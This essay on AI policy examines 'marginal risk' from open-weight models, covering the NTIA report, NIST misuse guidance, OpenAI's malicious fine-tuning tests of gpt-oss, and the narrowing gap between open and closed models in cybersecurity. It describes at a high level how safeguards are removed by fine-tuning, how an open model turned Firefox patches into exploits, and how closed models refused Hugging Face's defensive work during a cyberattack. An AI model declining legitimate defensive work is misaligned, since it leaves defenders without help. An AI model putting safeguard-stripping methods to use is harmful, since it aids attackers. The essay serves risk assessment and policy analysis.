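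Developers partly agree, since their frameworks rely on account checks and monitoring as well as on training models to refuse. But they think some protection has to come from the model. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, the blogger Cullen argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight model should test the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify it.

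Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell from a model's test scores how much harm it will cause. But their argument is less convincing as a reason not to test open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can add protections around it later. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on email services, hosting companies and the police to do that.

### The NTIA report and NIST's draft guidance

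The US government soon adopted the idea of marginal risk. In July 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published a report on open-weight models, as a 2023 executive order had directed. The report defined marginal risks as those unique to powerful open-weight models when compared with existing technologies, including closed models. On public safety, NTIA considered whether open weights would help non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or enable cyberattacks by automating the discovery of software flaws.

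NTIA weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government to collect evidence rather than restrict open weights, though the government could still impose restrictions later. According to Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that evidence would include how long abilities in the leading closed models take to appear in open ones.

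NIST applied the idea to developers. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also called AI 800-1, is draft voluntary guidance on deliberate harm to public safety, and it applies only to the risk a model adds. It gives developers seven objectives:

1. Identify potential misuse risk.
2. Plan to manage it.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the misuse risk of deploying the model.
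5. Reduce that risk before deployment.
6. Monitor and respond to misuse.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk.

The developer of an open-weight model can do little on its own about the sixth objective, because it cannot see most of what users do. NIST therefore suggests that platforms hosting models set terms of service and watch for misuse. NIST also comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's position when it notes that a model may help with only some of the tasks an attack requires. Controls on physical materials, for instance, may affect the risk much more than a model's answers do.

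NIST published the first draft of its guidelines on misuse risk in July 2024 and received comments from more than 70 experts. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the changes in the second draft, released in January 2025. The second draft emphasizes marginal risk more, is more useful to developers of open models, and adds advice for other companies in the supply chain. It also adds appendices on measuring misuse risk, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyberattacks.

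President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance within days of the second draft's release. NIST took comments until March 15, 2025, and does not appear to have published a final version since.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI returned to open weights with two models called gpt-oss. Before releasing them, it tried to gather some evidence about misuse by fine-tuning the larger model as an attacker might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this "malicious fine-tuning" in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release either version.

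OpenAI used the results to judge whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to OpenAI's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own advanced training methods had not done so. The altered models performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do. These findings contributed to the decision to release it.

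Using both tests is better than using either alone. The second compares OpenAI's model with whatever others had already published, so by itself it would be open to the objection about rising baselines. The first largely meets that objection because the High threshold does not change when a competitor releases something.

The tests still have limits. OpenAI judged its own model and covered only two domains. It also had to stop testing before the release, and attackers can keep improving their methods for years afterward. They will probably lose interest in gpt-oss, though, as better open models appear.

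### A gap of three to seven months

In late 2026, open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his analysis, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was 64 days old when Kimi came out. By December 3, no better open model had come out, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

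Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap there at six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks, compared with four to six on public ones.

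Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An unskilled scammer would probably have to rent access from a hosting company, which might notice the misuse, while a state could run the model privately.

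The small gap between open and closed models makes it easier for a developer to argue that releasing an open model adds little risk, because closed models with the same abilities have been available for months and another open model will probably follow soon. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users by controlling closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

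The comparison between open and closed models also depends on their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably point out that the safeguards on closed models often failed too. As those safeguards improve, an equally capable open model adds more risk, even if its own abilities don't change.

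A few months' delay can also be useful. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Six or seven months is enough time to fix many known flaws, but probably not to replace old equipment in a hospital or power station.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues relied on the assumption that defenders will have better tools, which now looks less secure. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. To calculate the marginal risk, one would also need to know what a skilled attacker would have charged for the same work and how quickly Firefox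 could deliver its updates.

Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that Hugging Face asked closed models for help during a cyberattack and used an open GLM model instead when they refused. It also describes White House threats in July 2026 to bar American companies from using Chinese models, and a letter opposing restrictions on open models that 235 companies had signed within days. Such a ban might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because a criminal could still download the weights.

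OpenAI's closed model Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one could reach that level around March or April 2027, although AISI cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in hacking ability. The developer of an open model at that level could truthfully say that the ability already existed, but it would still be giving everyone an ability that OpenAI considered dangerous enough to pause development over.
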